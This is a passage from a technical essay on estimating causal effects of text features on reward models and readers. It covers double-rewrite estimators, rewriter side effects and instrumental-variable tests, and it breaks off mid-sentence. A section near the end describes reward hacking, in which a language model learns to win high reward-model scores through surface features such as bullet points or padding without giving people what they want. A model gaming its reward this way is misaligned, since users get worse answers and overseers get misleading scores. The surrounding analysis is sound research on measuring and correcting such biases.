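In general, let $y_i'$ be the rewrite of answer $i$ with the feature flipped, let $y_i''$ be the return rewrite, and let $r$ be the reward model's score. The estimator, also called RATE, is the average of

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} r(y_i'') - r(y_i') & \text{if the original has the feature,}\\ r(y_i') - r(y_i'') & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

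Each $\delta_i$ is the score of a version with the feature minus the score of a version without it. An analyst can also average separately over the answers that originally had the feature and those that didn't. The two averages can differ, for example if removing courtesy from a polite answer lowers its score more than adding courtesy to a blunt one raises it.

### What has to hold for the errors to cancel

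Reber and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased under two assumptions. Let $A$ be the features the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and let $\xi$ be those it may change, such as spelling.

They assume that the rewriter's errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether it adds politeness or removes it, $\xi$ ends up with the same distribution. They also assume that the reward is additive in those errors:

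$$r = a(T, A) + b(\xi).$$

The average of $b(\xi)$ is then the same for both rewrites, so it drops out of the difference.

An analyst can look for evidence against the assumption about direction by comparing $y_i'$ with $y_i''$ on typos, length, formality and anything else that seems relevant. If the polite versions are consistently more formal, the assumption is false, unless formality counts as part of politeness. Even if the versions match on every feature compared, they may still differ in something nobody measured.

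The proof also assumes that the rewriter makes all its corrections in one pass. Suppose it fixes only half of the typos each time, and each typo lowers the score by 0.1 points. A polite answer with eight typos has four after it is made impolite and two after it is made polite again, so the polite version scores 0.2 points higher even if politeness has no effect. Impolite answers with as many typos produce the opposite error. The two errors cancel in the overall average if both kinds of answer are equally common, but not if typos are concentrated in one kind. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models paraphrased texts repeatedly, similarity to the original dropped at the first pass and then mostly held steady. This is some reassurance, but a few leftover typos would barely affect a measure of overall similarity.

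Additivity is easier to test because a reward model can score any text. The analyst can take polite and impolite versions of the same answers and score each version with and without typos. If typos lower the score by two points in impolite answers and by one point in polite ones, the reward isn't additive.

A failure of additivity is less serious than errors that depend on direction. If only additivity fails, the estimator still gives an isolated effect of politeness, but for text whose typos the rewriter has removed. In the earlier definition, this changes $P^*$, the distribution of the other features. The change matters if the reward model will mostly score untidy text.

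### A bias that survives the second rewrite

Suppose a reward model gives no points for politeness and two points for warmth. A polite, warm answer scores 6. When the rewriter makes the answer impolite, it also removes the warmth, and the score falls to 4. When it makes the answer polite again, it restores the warmth, and the score returns to 6. The single rewrite and the double rewrite both estimate the effect of politeness as 6 − 4 = 2, although the true effect is zero.

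If the rewriter does this only some of the time, the bias is

$$E[b(\xi) \mid \text{rewritten to be polite}] - E[b(\xi) \mid \text{rewritten to be impolite}].$$

For example, if 90 percent of the polite rewrites are warm and 40 percent of the impolite ones are, the bias is 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. Rewriting more answers won't reduce it.

Reber and colleagues suggest checking whether the return rewrites have the same distribution of scores as the originals. In their sentiment data the distributions differ, which shows that the rewriter changed something besides sentiment. But in the warmth example the scores match perfectly and the estimate is still wrong.

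Something similar may have happened in one of the published rewrites. GPT-4o was asked to make a positive answer about a degree in criminal justice negative, and it turned a list of what the degree is "able to" do into a list of what it is "unable to" do. ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored the original 0.107, the rewrite 0.039, and the rewrite back to positive 0.109. The estimated effect is therefore 0.068 with the single rewrite and 0.070 with the double rewrite. Much of either estimate could be a penalty for changing the answer's content, which the second rewrite doesn't remove.

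### How well the method did in experiments

In the experiment on vowels, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, and varied how many words had them. As typos became more common, the single rewrite and the plain comparison of original reviews both showed an increasingly negative effect of starting with a vowel. The estimate from the double rewrite stayed near zero. This was a favourable case, because GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whichever way it flips the feature.

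They also tested the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which they treated as a reward model. Length should hardly affect its scores. They selected about 9,000 film reviews so that length and positive sentiment were unrelated at first, then increased the correlation until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The estimate from the plain comparison changed sharply as the correlation grew. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed close to zero, though the one from the single rewrite drifted downwards.

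Reber and colleagues argue that if the errors failed to cancel, the estimate would change in response to correlations like these. That is true of some errors, such as unfinished corrections when typos are concentrated in one group. But the rewriter that adds and removes warmth gets every pair wrong by the same two points, so the estimate stays biased by that amount however the analyst selects the answers.

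The true effects are unknown in the comparison of leading reward models. The plain comparison gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite, and smaller effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of plain comparisons. The company NCSOFT built one of the models to try to correct several biases in another, including a preference for length. Under the double rewrite, the improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

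An answer about solid-state drives shows how apparent length bias can shrink. The short, carelessly formatted original scored 0.134. The longer rewrite scored 0.174, and it still scored 0.163 after GPT-4o shortened it again, so removing the extra length removed only about a quarter of the gain.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length persisted, along with sycophancy and overconfidence. "Longer" is also an ambiguous treatment. Long answers that people write often contain more information, whereas a rewriter told to change only the length has to add words without adding much content. The two methods may disagree partly because they measure the effects of different kinds of length.

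Reber and colleagues admit that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite and that judging it is subjective, though they find it fairly easy to do by reading. Sometimes the feature doesn't make sense for a text. When they changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

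### Measuring off-target changes

Other researchers have since measured how much language models change when they rewrite. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, placed each text in a space with four dimensions: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They then asked models for specific changes and measured what they call orthogonality:

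$$\text{orthogonality} = \frac{\text{movement at right angles to the request}}{\text{total movement}}.$$

If a model makes a text harder to read, as requested, but also makes it more formal by the same amount, the orthogonality is 0.71. The best Llama model in the study had a median of 0.718, so its typical rewrite changed unrequested features about as much as the requested one. Telling a smaller model to change nothing else didn't solve the problem.

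The unrequested changes followed common correlations between features. The best Llama model also made texts more formal when asked only to make them harder to read. Its median error was 0.404 when a request fitted this correlation between difficulty and formality, and 0.535 when a request went against it. An analyst who used this model to study reading difficulty would attribute some of formality's effect to difficulty, unless the model added as much formality when making texts easier.

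Newer models also change a text a lot when they rewrite it. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. When asked to improve a story while preserving its meaning, all three models shifted all 13 measures of style in the same direction, by an average of 1.11 standard deviations. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced this only to 0.76. Such shifts are harmless in a double rewrite if they happen in every rewrite. Contractions became rarer in transcripts of speech and slightly more common in recollections that were already formal, which suggests that the models pull texts towards a common style from both sides. The double rewrite needs something like this pull. But van Nuenen didn't ask the models to flip a feature and flip it back, so the study can't show whether their errors depend on the direction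 of the flip.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to grade rewrites from 1 to 10. Simple rewrites averaged 9.38 for adding a feature and 7.97 for removing one. A more guided procedure narrowed the gap, with averages of 9.60 and 9.32.

Politeness can be especially hard to change on its own. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite remarks from Werewolf, a game in which players accuse each other of secretly being wolves. Two researchers judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning, without knowing which style the model had aimed for. Both agreed that the meaning was kept in 7 of 10 blunt rewrites, 11 of 13 friendly ones and 12 of 13 deferential ones, but in only 1 of 13 that relied on hints. One of the hinting rewrites turned an accusation into a remark that left everyone else to decide what the player's behaviour meant. The samples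 are too small to show whether blunt and friendly rewrites differ in how often they keep the meaning, but hinting clearly changed more than the tone.

The two researchers also had low agreement about meaning, with a kappa of 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged 81.8 percent of 282 rewritten claims consistent with the originals, but their kappa was 0.25. Judging rewrites by reading them may therefore be less reliable than Reber and colleagues suggest.

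Automatic checks can also miss unintended changes. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), a study of politeness in prompts, limited changes in length and reported an average cosine similarity of 0.932 between the embeddings of original and rewritten prompts, which it took as a sign that the prompts' other characteristics were largely preserved. But van Nuenen's rewrites had average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 despite large changes in style, so a high similarity score is weak evidence that little else has changed. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for changing the gender of the person in a text. A second model judges every edit, and five automatic checks cover problems such as leftover gender markers and changes in length, but these checks would still miss a change in warmth.

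Even small edits can alter an argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models student essays about self-driving cars and asked for minimal edits. The edited essays had 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns, while the students' own revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5 percent. One student wrote that the benefits of the cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. An edit meant only to fix grammar changed this to the claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The models had seen an expert's comments on each essay, which may explain some of the changes.

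A placebo edit can show how much of a response comes from rewriting itself. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the model changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. They then repeated an earlier study of how gender and style affect medical advice from language models, and effects differed significantly from those of paraphrasing in only 5 of 120 tests.

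This objection is stronger against studies that count changed answers than against RATE, because random changes in either direction add to a count but tend to cancel in an average of score differences. A placebo paraphrase also can't detect changes that the rewriter makes only when it flips the feature. If a model removes warmth whenever it removes politeness but keeps warmth when paraphrasing, the paraphrase will have no effect and the estimate for politeness will still be wrong.

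### Querying a model and asking people

A reward model can score the original and both rewrites, and scoring one version doesn't affect the score of the next. The analyst therefore sees both potential outcomes for each pair of texts, which is impossible with a human reader. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60. If someone suspects that warmth explains a result, the analyst can write new versions that vary warmth and politeness separately and score them the same day.

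Some models give different responses to the same text. When Li and colleagues had language models play Werewolf, replaying a day of the game with unchanged text altered 14 to 16 percent of the votes. The researchers therefore compared the rewritten versions with repeated runs of the original. An analyst who uses a chatbot as a judge should do the same.

Human readers respond more slowly and less consistently, and each version needs its own randomly chosen group of them. A study needs nearly 400 readers per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent approval. Testing every objection with new versions quickly becomes expensive.

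Tests on a reward model can't replace tests on people, because reward models and people can favour different answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the double-rewrite procedure to make pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature, and gave the same pairs to reward models and chatbot judges. The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 percent of the time. For reward models, the figure was above 50 percent on jargon and vagueness but about 15 percent on list formatting. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since one person changing their mind can reverse a two-to-one vote. The people also saw the two answers side by side, which may have drawn their attention to features they would have missed in a single answer.

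In the earlier world A, readers approve of politeness, and in world B they approve of warmth, which often accompanies politeness. A reward model fitted to answers from either world could learn to reward politeness. Testing the model on a perfect rewrite would reveal whether it does, but not which world the readers live in. The company has to show rewritten answers to readers to find that out.

The double rewrite is useful there as well. If one group reads people's original answers and another reads a language model's rewrites, their responses may differ because of the model's polish. Both groups read polished text if one gets the outward rewrites and the other gets the return rewrites. As with a reward model, this helps only if the rewriter makes the same off-target changes in both directions.

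## Instruments and the exclusion restriction

An instrument can seem to make the search for missing features unnecessary. Suppose a company's chatbot answers customers' questions, and the company adds "be polite" to the chatbot's instructions for a randomly chosen half of the questions. Polite answers may differ from blunt ones in many other ways, but the company can use only the variation in politeness that the added line produces. Because the company added the line at random, this variation is unrelated to the question or the customer.

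Let $V$ be 1 if the instructions include the line and 0 if they don't. $T$ records whether the answer is polite and $Y$ whether the customer approves of it. The ratio estimator divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the treatment:

$$\hat\tau_{IV} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(V,T)} = \frac{E[Y \mid V=1]-E[Y \mid V=0]}{E[T \mid V=1]-E[T \mid V=0]}.$$

Econometricians usually write the instrumental variables estimand as Cov(Z,Y)/Cov(Z,D), where Z is the instrument, D is the treatment and Y is the outcome. When the instrument has two values, this equals the difference in mean outcome between those values divided by the difference in mean treatment.

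Suppose the line raises the share of polite answers from 10 to 50 percent, and politeness adds 0.1 to the probability of approval. If the line did nothing else, approval would rise by 0.04, and dividing by 0.4 would give the correct effect of 0.1. But suppose the line also makes each answer 50 words longer, and each extra word adds 0.001 to the probability of approval. Then

$$\hat\tau_{IV} = \frac{0.4 \times 0.1 + 50 \times 0.001}{0.4} = \frac{0.09}{0.4} = 0.225.$$

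The estimate is more than twice the true effect, even though the company randomised correctly. A weaker instrument makes the error larger. If the line raised politeness by only 0.1 but still added 50 words, the estimate would be 0.6.

The exclusion restriction fails in this example because the line affects approval through length as well as politeness. It would hold if the treatment were the whole answer, because customers never see the line and it can affect them only through the text. But the codebook function reduces the text to polite or not polite, so the restriction holds for politeness only if the line changes nothing else in the text that affects their approval.

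Language models make such changes easily, but the company can look for them before any customer responds. Because the company added the line at random, a difference in average length between the two sets of answers must come from the line or from chance. The same comparison works for any other feature someone thinks to measure.

### Instruments that agree with each other

Analysts with several instruments often check whether they give the same estimate. Suppose the company tries a second line, "be extremely polite", on another random set of questions. It raises the share of polite answers by 0.8 and adds 100 words, twice as much as the first line in both respects. The estimate is

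$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1 + 100 \times 0.001}{0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.8} = 0.225.$$

The two lines agree exactly, and both are wrong.

The Sargan–Hansen test is the usual formal version of this check. The analyst estimates the effect $\hat\tau$ from all the instruments together, computes the residuals $Y_i - \hat\tau T_i$, and regresses them on the instruments. In the simplest version, the test statistic is the number of observations times the share of the residuals' variation that the instruments explain. A large value means the instruments give different estimates of the effect. In the example, the average residual is the same with either line as with no line, because $0.09 - 0.225 \times 0.4$ and $0.18 - 0.225 \times 0.8$ are both zero, so more data wouldn't help the test detect the problem.

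The test can detect bias only if the instruments are biased by different amounts. A third line, "be polite but brief", might raise politeness by 0.4 and add only 10 words, which gives an estimate of 0.125. With enough data, the test would detect the difference between 0.125 and 0.225, but it wouldn't show that the true effect is 0.1. Valid instruments can also give different estimates. If politeness matters more in answers about refunds than in answers about opening hours, and two lines make different kinds of answers polite, they estimate different average effects.

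Some methods try to select the valid instruments from a set of candidates. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two such rules for linear models with constant effects. The majority rule assumes that more than half of the candidates are valid. The plurality rule assumes only that the valid instruments outnumber any group of invalid ones that give the same wrong estimate. Both assumptions are risky when all the instruments are instructions to one language model, because the model's habits may affect every instruction in the same way. If nine instructions lengthen answers in proportion to politeness and a tenth changes only politeness, both rules will discard the tenth.

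### How many instruments a text needs

The company could instead treat length as a second treatment and estimate both effects. Let $a$ be the effect of politeness and $b$ the effect of one extra word. The lines "be polite" and "be polite but brief" give two equations:

$$0.4a + 50b = 0.09, \qquad 0.4a + 10b = 0.05.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $b = 0.001$, and then $a = 0.1$, so both estimates are correct. The line "be extremely polite" would not have helped, because its equation is the first equation doubled.

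In general, separating the effects of $K$ features takes at least $K$ instruments, which must shift the features in sufficiently different combinations. If the company represented each answer by an embedding of 768 numbers, it would need at least 768 instructions, and at least one more to run a Sargan–Hansen test. The instructions would still have to affect approval only through those 768 numbers, which is the same sufficiency assumption that the instrument was supposed to make unnecessary.

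These calculations also assume that effects are linear. If they can take any form, the instrument must satisfy a stronger requirement called completeness. For a treatment $X$, it states that the only function $\psi$ with

$$E[\psi(X) \mid V] = 0$$

at every value of the instrument is $\psi(X) = 0$. Otherwise, an analyst could add $\psi$ to the assumed effect of the treatment without changing the predicted average outcome under any instruction.

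Suppose an answer can be blunt, polite or effusive. Without the added line, the shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent, and with it they are 20, 40 and 40 percent. If approval is 50 percent for blunt answers and 60 percent for the other two kinds, average approval is 55 percent without the line and 58 percent with it. Approval rates of 54, 44 and 74 percent give the same averages, even though polite answers now score 10 points lower than blunt ones instead of 10 points higher. The company could compare the three kinds of answers directly, but that comparison could be confounded, which is the problem the instrument was meant to avoid.

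The company needs at least three instructions if there are three kinds of answers, and at least as many instructions as there are possible texts if the treatment is the whole text. When the treatment has only a few values, an analyst can test completeness by checking the rank of the table of shares. For continuous treatments there is usually no such test. Guo and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Canay, Santos and Shaikh that completeness is generally untestable without further restrictions.

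### Pearl's inequality and exact texts

A single instrument can sometimes be refuted without a second one. Pearl (1995), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, derived an inequality that every valid instrument must satisfy when the treatment is discrete:

$$\max_x \sum_y \max_v P(x, y \mid v) \le 1.$$

To see why, take one text $x$ and one response $y$. The probability that instruction $v$ leads to text $x$ and the customer responds with $y$ can't exceed the probability that a randomly chosen customer would respond to $x$ with $y$. If the instrument is valid, that second probability is the same for every instruction. The second probabilities sum to 1 over the possible responses, so the first ones sum to at most 1, even if we use a different instruction for each response.

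For example, suppose the chatbot often sends the same apology. Without the added line, 70 percent of all customers receive the apology and approve of it. With the line, 60 percent receive it and disapprove. The sum is 1.3, but 70 percent of customers can't be inclined to like the apology if 60 percent would dislike it. Either the line affected customers' approval other than through the chatbot's reply, or the company did not assign it at random.

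The inequality is useless for texts that rarely recur. With two instructions, if every text has a probability of at most 0.5 under each of them, then

$$\sum_y \max_v P(x,y \mid v) \le \sum_y \big[P(x,y \mid 0) + P(x,y \mid 1)\big] = P(x \mid 0) + P(x \mid 1) \le 1.$$

The inequality therefore can't be violated, whatever the customers do. With $k$ instructions, the same is true if no text has a probability above $1/k$. The 200-token letter described earlier had a probability of about $10^{-60}$, so no realistic number of instructions would make a violation possible.

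An analyst can apply the inequality to the label instead of the text, since many answers share the label "polite". Suppose that, without the added line, customers approve of 40 percent of impolite answers and 50 percent of polite ones, and that the extra 50 words raise these rates to 45 and 55 percent. The sum in Pearl's inequality is then 0.9 for impolite answers and 0.5 for polite ones. Both are below the limit of 1, so the instrument passes, although its estimate is still 0.225.

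A stronger test is available if the line never makes an answer less polite, an assumption called monotonicity. In that case, for every response $y$,

$$P(y, T{=}1 \mid V{=}1) \ge P(y, T{=}1 \mid V{=}0), \qquad P(y, T{=}0 \mid V{=}1) \le P(y, T{=}0 \mid V{=}0).$$

The example also passes this test. Sun (2021), in *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, notes that earlier work has shown these inequalities to be sharp when the treatment and the instrument are both binary, so any data that satisfy them could have come from a valid instrument.

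For the chatbot, suppose that length has no effect, so the line is a valid instrument. Suppose also that 10 percent of answers are polite with or without the line, and 50 percent are impolite either way. Customers approve of 50 percent of the always-polite answers and 45 percent of the never-polite ones. The line makes the remaining 40 percent polite, which raises their approval rate from 33.75 to 56.25 percent. Every recorded share is the same as before, but 0.225 is now the correct effect for the answers that the line changed. Only a record of something else, such as length, could help the company tell the two cases apart.

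### Continuous treatments

Pearl suspected that instruments for continuous treatments can't be tested without further assumptions, and Gunsilius (2019) proved it in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*. The result applies when no single value of the treatment has a positive probability at a given value of the instrument. Any pattern of treatments and outcomes could then have arisen with a valid instrument, so even with unlimited data, no test can reject invalid instruments more often than it is allowed to reject valid ones.

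In the proof, the treatment depends on the instrument and hidden causes, and the outcome depends on the treatment and hidden causes. Gunsilius constructs the first relationship so that the instrument's value can always be worked out from the treatment and the hidden causes together. The outcome can then vary with the instrument in any way, while formally depending only on the treatment and the hidden causes. The construction repeatedly halves the range of the treatment and swaps the halves, which is possible because a continuous range can be halved forever. It can fail when the treatment is discrete. If 70 percent of customers get the stock apology under one instruction and 60 percent get it under the other, at least 30 percent must get it under both, and for them the instruction can't be worked out from the apology and the hidden causes.

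Texts are discrete, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But a similar construction works for two instructions if no text has a probability above 0.5 under either. It arranges the hidden causes so that no customer would get the same text under both instructions. Any direct effect of the instruction could then equally be explained by the difference between the two texts, so no test based on the instruction and the exact text can refute the exclusion restriction.

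Gunsilius also showed that some testable implications return if the relationships are continuous. If the treatment changes only gradually with the instrument, and the outcome only gradually with the treatment, a tiny change in the instrument shouldn't always cause a jump of at least some fixed size in either of them. If it does, the instrument is invalid. There are also testable implications if the relationships are monotonic, meaning that the treatment never falls as the instrument rises and the outcome never falls as the treatment rises. Gunsilius expects practical tests based on continuity or monotonicity alone to have little power.

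Continuity is hard to defend for text. An instruction is usually either present or absent, so it can't be varied by tiny amounts. The steering strength that Feldman and colleagues varied is continuous, but the text it produces isn't, as when the reply about leaf blowers changed sides. If approval jumped at that point, the likely explanation would be a failure of continuity, and the jump would be little evidence about exclusion. Embeddings don't solve the problem, because adding the word "not" may barely move an embedding while reversing what readers think of the answer.

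### Coarsening the treatment

The label "polite" has only two values, so an analyst can at least test an instrument for it. But the codebook function that assigns the label merges many different texts into each value. Sun showed that merging a treatment's values, which economists call coarsening, can make a valid instrument invalid.

Sun's numerical example translates easily into levels of politeness. Readers score blunt answers between 0 and 1, polite ones between 1 and 2, and effusive ones between 2 and 3. An instruction changes the shares as follows:

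| Answer | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 50% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Polite | 40% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Effusive | 10% | 50% | 2.5 |

The instruction affects scores only through these three levels, so it is a valid instrument for them. Suppose the codebook function labels both polite and effusive answers "polite". The share of answers with this label and a score between 1 and 2 falls from 40 to 10 percent. This share should not fall under the monotonicity test, so the test rejects the instrument.

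The test correctly rejects the exclusion restriction for the coarse label. The instruction changes 40 percent of all answers from polite to effusive, which raises their scores without changing their label. The average score rises from 1.1 to 1.6, but the share labelled polite rises only from 50 to 60 percent, so the ratio estimator gives 0.5/0.1 = 5. This is too large, since even changing an answer from blunt to effusive raises its score by only 2 points on average.

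*On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) gives another example in which merging treatment levels makes a valid instrument fail a test. *The impact of coarsening an exposure on partial identifiability* (2024) constructs a case in which the instrument still meets the formal conditions after coarsening, but the effect of the coarse treatment has no clear meaning. This is the consistency failure described earlier, where one label covers both a brief thank you and a paragraph of flattery, and a valid instrument doesn't fix it.

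Sun illustrated the problem with Card's study of the effect of schooling on wages, which used growing up near a four-year college as an instrument for years of schooling. When Kitagawa reduced schooling to whether someone had at least 16 years of it, a test rejected the instrument. Sun tested the original number of years, with data on 3,010 men, and did not reject the instrument.

Coarsening may not explain the difference, though. *Testing Instrument Validity with Covariates* (2021) found that, among people on the same side of the 16-year cutoff, schooling had a similar distribution whether or not they had grown up near a college. It also found that a violation visible in the raw data was no longer evident after adjustment for other characteristics. Sun acknowledges that very few people had the lowest or highest number of years of schooling, so the new test relied mainly on whether living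 near a college went with more schooling. Passing such a test is little evidence that college proximity affects wages only through schooling.

The comparison within each side of the cutoff suggests a check for text. The company could train a classifier on just the answers labelled polite to predict which came from questions with the added line. If the classifier does well, the line may have changed more than the label. But the classifier may also do well because the line made the chatbot polite about new topics, so its success doesn't prove that exclusion fails.

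Suppose the answers pass this check perfectly, so that the polite answers have the same distribution with and without the line, and so do the impolite ones. If the company shows the answers to randomly chosen readers, the ratio estimator then equals the raw difference in approval between polite and impolite answers. This difference is the natural effect, so the company would have gained nothing by using an instrument.

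Sun recommends testing the uncoarsened treatment when that is the treatment of interest. For text, that treatment is the exact wording, so exclusion holds by design, but there is almost nothing to test or estimate.

### Testing for independence

Guo and colleagues propose a way to test a single instrument even when the treatment is continuous. They avoid Gunsilius's impossibility result by assuming more about how the data arise. In their model, a valid instrument affects the treatment, the treatment affects the outcome, and hidden causes and random noise simply add to both:

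$$T = g(V) + \text{hidden causes and noise}, \qquad Y = f(T) + \text{hidden causes and noise}.$$

The analyst splits the data and uses one part to find a function $h$ such that $Y - h(T)$ averages zero at every value of the instrument. On the other part, the analyst computes the auxiliary variable

$$A = Y - h(T)$$

and tests whether it is independent of $V$. Independence is a stronger requirement than an average of zero, because the spread and shape of $A$ must not vary with $V$ either. If the instrument is valid and completeness holds, $h$ equals $f$, so $A$ contains only hidden causes and noise and must be independent of $V$. Dependence therefore refutes either the instrument or the model.

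The test is better at detecting failures of randomisation than failures of exclusion. Guo and colleagues prove that in linear models it can detect an instrument that shares hidden causes with the outcome, if certain noise terms aren't normally distributed. But in those models it can't detect an instrument whose only fault is a direct effect on the outcome. A company that randomises its instructions has already dealt with shared hidden causes, but it still needs a test for direct effects.

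In nonlinear models, the test still misses a direct effect that is a linear function of the instrument's effect on the treatment. In the chatbot example, the line "be polite" raises approval by 0.05 through length, which is 0.125 times its effect on politeness, and the ratio is the same for "be extremely polite". The test can't distinguish this case, where the effect of politeness is 0.1, from one where the instrument is valid and the effect is 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.225.

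With an instruction that is either present or absent, the direct effect always has this form, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points. Detecting the direct effect requires an instrument with at least three values. For example, the company could ask for politeness on a scale from 1 to 10. If politeness levelled off at 6 while answers kept getting longer, the test might detect it.

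Guo and colleagues also state a condition under which the test detects every invalid instrument. It requires a certain derivative of the joint density of $A$ and $V$ to be nonzero over some range. This can hold only if $A$ and $V$ are dependent, so the condition comes close to assuming what the test is supposed to detect.

The model is also a poor fit for yes-or-no responses. If politeness raises approval from 40 to 50 percent, $A$ is −0.4 or 0.6 for impolite answers and −0.5 or 0.5 for polite ones. An instruction that makes more answers polite changes how often each value occurs, so with enough data the test would reject even a valid instrument. The test is better suited to outcomes on a fine scale, such as the scores of a reward model.

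### The actual feature as an instrument for the perceived one

Researchers have proposed several instruments for studies of text and for training language models. Imai and Nakamura (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, want to estimate the effect of a feature as readers perceive it. Two people can read the same biography and disagree about whether the candidate has a military background. Readers who admire the army may be more likely both to notice a mention of service and to like the candidate, so simply comparing those who noticed with those who didn't would give a biased estimate.

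Their instrument is the feature actually present in the text. They adjust for the text's other features with the deconfounder described earlier, then divide the feature's effect on ratings by its effect on perception. The result applies to readers who would perceive a military background only if the biography mentioned one. Suppose that mentioning service raises the average rating by 4 points, and that 80 percent of readers perceive a military background when the biography mentions it and 5 percent do when it doesn't. The estimated effect of perception is 4/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 5.3 points.

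Exclusion requires that military service in the text affect ratings only if readers perceive it. Imai and Nakamura assume this but admit that it may not be credible in some cases, since a feature can influence readers without their noticing it. They don't propose a way to test it. If 1 of the 4 points came from such unnoticed influence, the correct estimate would be 3/0.75 = 4.

Coarsening can also cause problems here. Some readers may assume that any politician of a certain age once served. A biography that describes two years at the front won't change their answer to a yes-or-no question about military background, but it may change how impressive they find that background. Asking readers to rate how extensive the service seemed would reveal some of this. Imai and Nakamura suggest asking about the feature after readers rate the candidate, because asking earlier may draw attention to it.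 But a reader who has just given a candidate a high rating may be more inclined to remember a war record.

### A reward model as an instrument

*Aligning as Debiasing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses an instrument to reduce toxic and biased language. In its causal model, the treatment is the language model and the outcome is the text it writes. The training data and the prompt are confounders. For example, if phrases like "pretty sure" often appear near insults in the training data, the model may respond to a confidently worded prompt with an insult.

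One proposal uses the reward model as the instrument. The reward model must not inherit biases from the training data or the prompt, and it must influence the output only by changing the language model. The second requirement is the exclusion restriction. It is plausible because the reward model's scores change the language model's parameters during training, and the reward model plays no further part when the language model writes.

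The requirement about inherited biases is much harder to satisfy. The reward models were existing classifiers fitted to human labels, and those labels may reflect the same associations between words as the training data. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may not fully meet the requirements and leave the problem to future work.

Their method doesn't compute an instrumental-variable estimate in any case. For each prompt, they compare the reward of the original model's output with that of the output from the model in training:

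$$w = |r_{\text{initial}} - r|.$$

They rescale this difference and use it to weight the training loss, so prompts on which the reward has changed a lot count for more. An instrument also has to vary, but each of their experiments uses a single reward model.

The weighting seems to help. In an experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, average toxicity as scored by the reward model fell to 0.083 with standard reinforcement learning and to 0.049 with the weighted version. Two classifiers not used in training also found less toxicity, with scores falling from 0.175 to 0.145 and from 0.078 to 0.057. These results support the weighting scheme but are not evidence that the reward model is a valid instrument. Even a valid instrument for this outcome would not show how a text affects its readers, because the outcome is the text itself.

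### Response templates and reward hacking

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) proposes an instrument for the problem of reward hacking, where a language model learns to get high scores through surface features, such as bullet points or a confident tone, without giving people what they want. Fokoué suggests randomly assigning response templates that constrain format independently of content, then using the ratio estimator to find the effect of response quality on human preferences.

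Fokoué states that the instrument must affect preferences only through the quality of the response and not through its surface features, but offers no argument or test to show that templates meet this condition. They seem unlikely to meet it. A template changes the format by design, so exclusion fails if people like bullet points. If the template leaves the content unchanged, it also changes quality little, and the estimator divides by a number close to zero. Random templates would make a better instrument for the effect of format, provided that they didn't also change the answers' content.

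The paper's simulation of reward hacking doesn't use the instrument. In it, a hidden variable affects both content quality and response length, while human preferences depend only on quality. The reward model's inputs are length and a noisy measure of quality. Length carries information about quality that the noisy measure misses, so ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect is zero.

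Fokoué then applies double machine learning, which removes the part of preferences and measured quality that length predicts and relates the remainders to each other. The paper reports that the resulting reward model gives length a weight of about zero. But if the relationships are linear, this procedure gives measured quality the same weight as the ordinary regression did, and it doesn't estimate a separate weight for length. The zero therefore seems to come from leaving length out of the reward. Leaving it out may be a sensible way to stop a language model from padding its answers, but the weight would also be zero if a developer left out a feature that people value.

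## Bounding the bias that no test can exclude

Features that nobody measured can still bias a study that passes all the checks so far. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong those features would have to be to overturn the result.

### The bound and the robustness value

Lin and colleagues give a bound of this kind in the 2025 paper where they define the isolated effect. They adapted it from Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, who developed a general theory of omitted-variable bias, the error that comes from leaving a relevant variable out of the adjustment. Let $\tau$ be the true isolated effect and $\tau_B$ the value an analyst would get with unlimited data by adjusting for the representation $B$. Then

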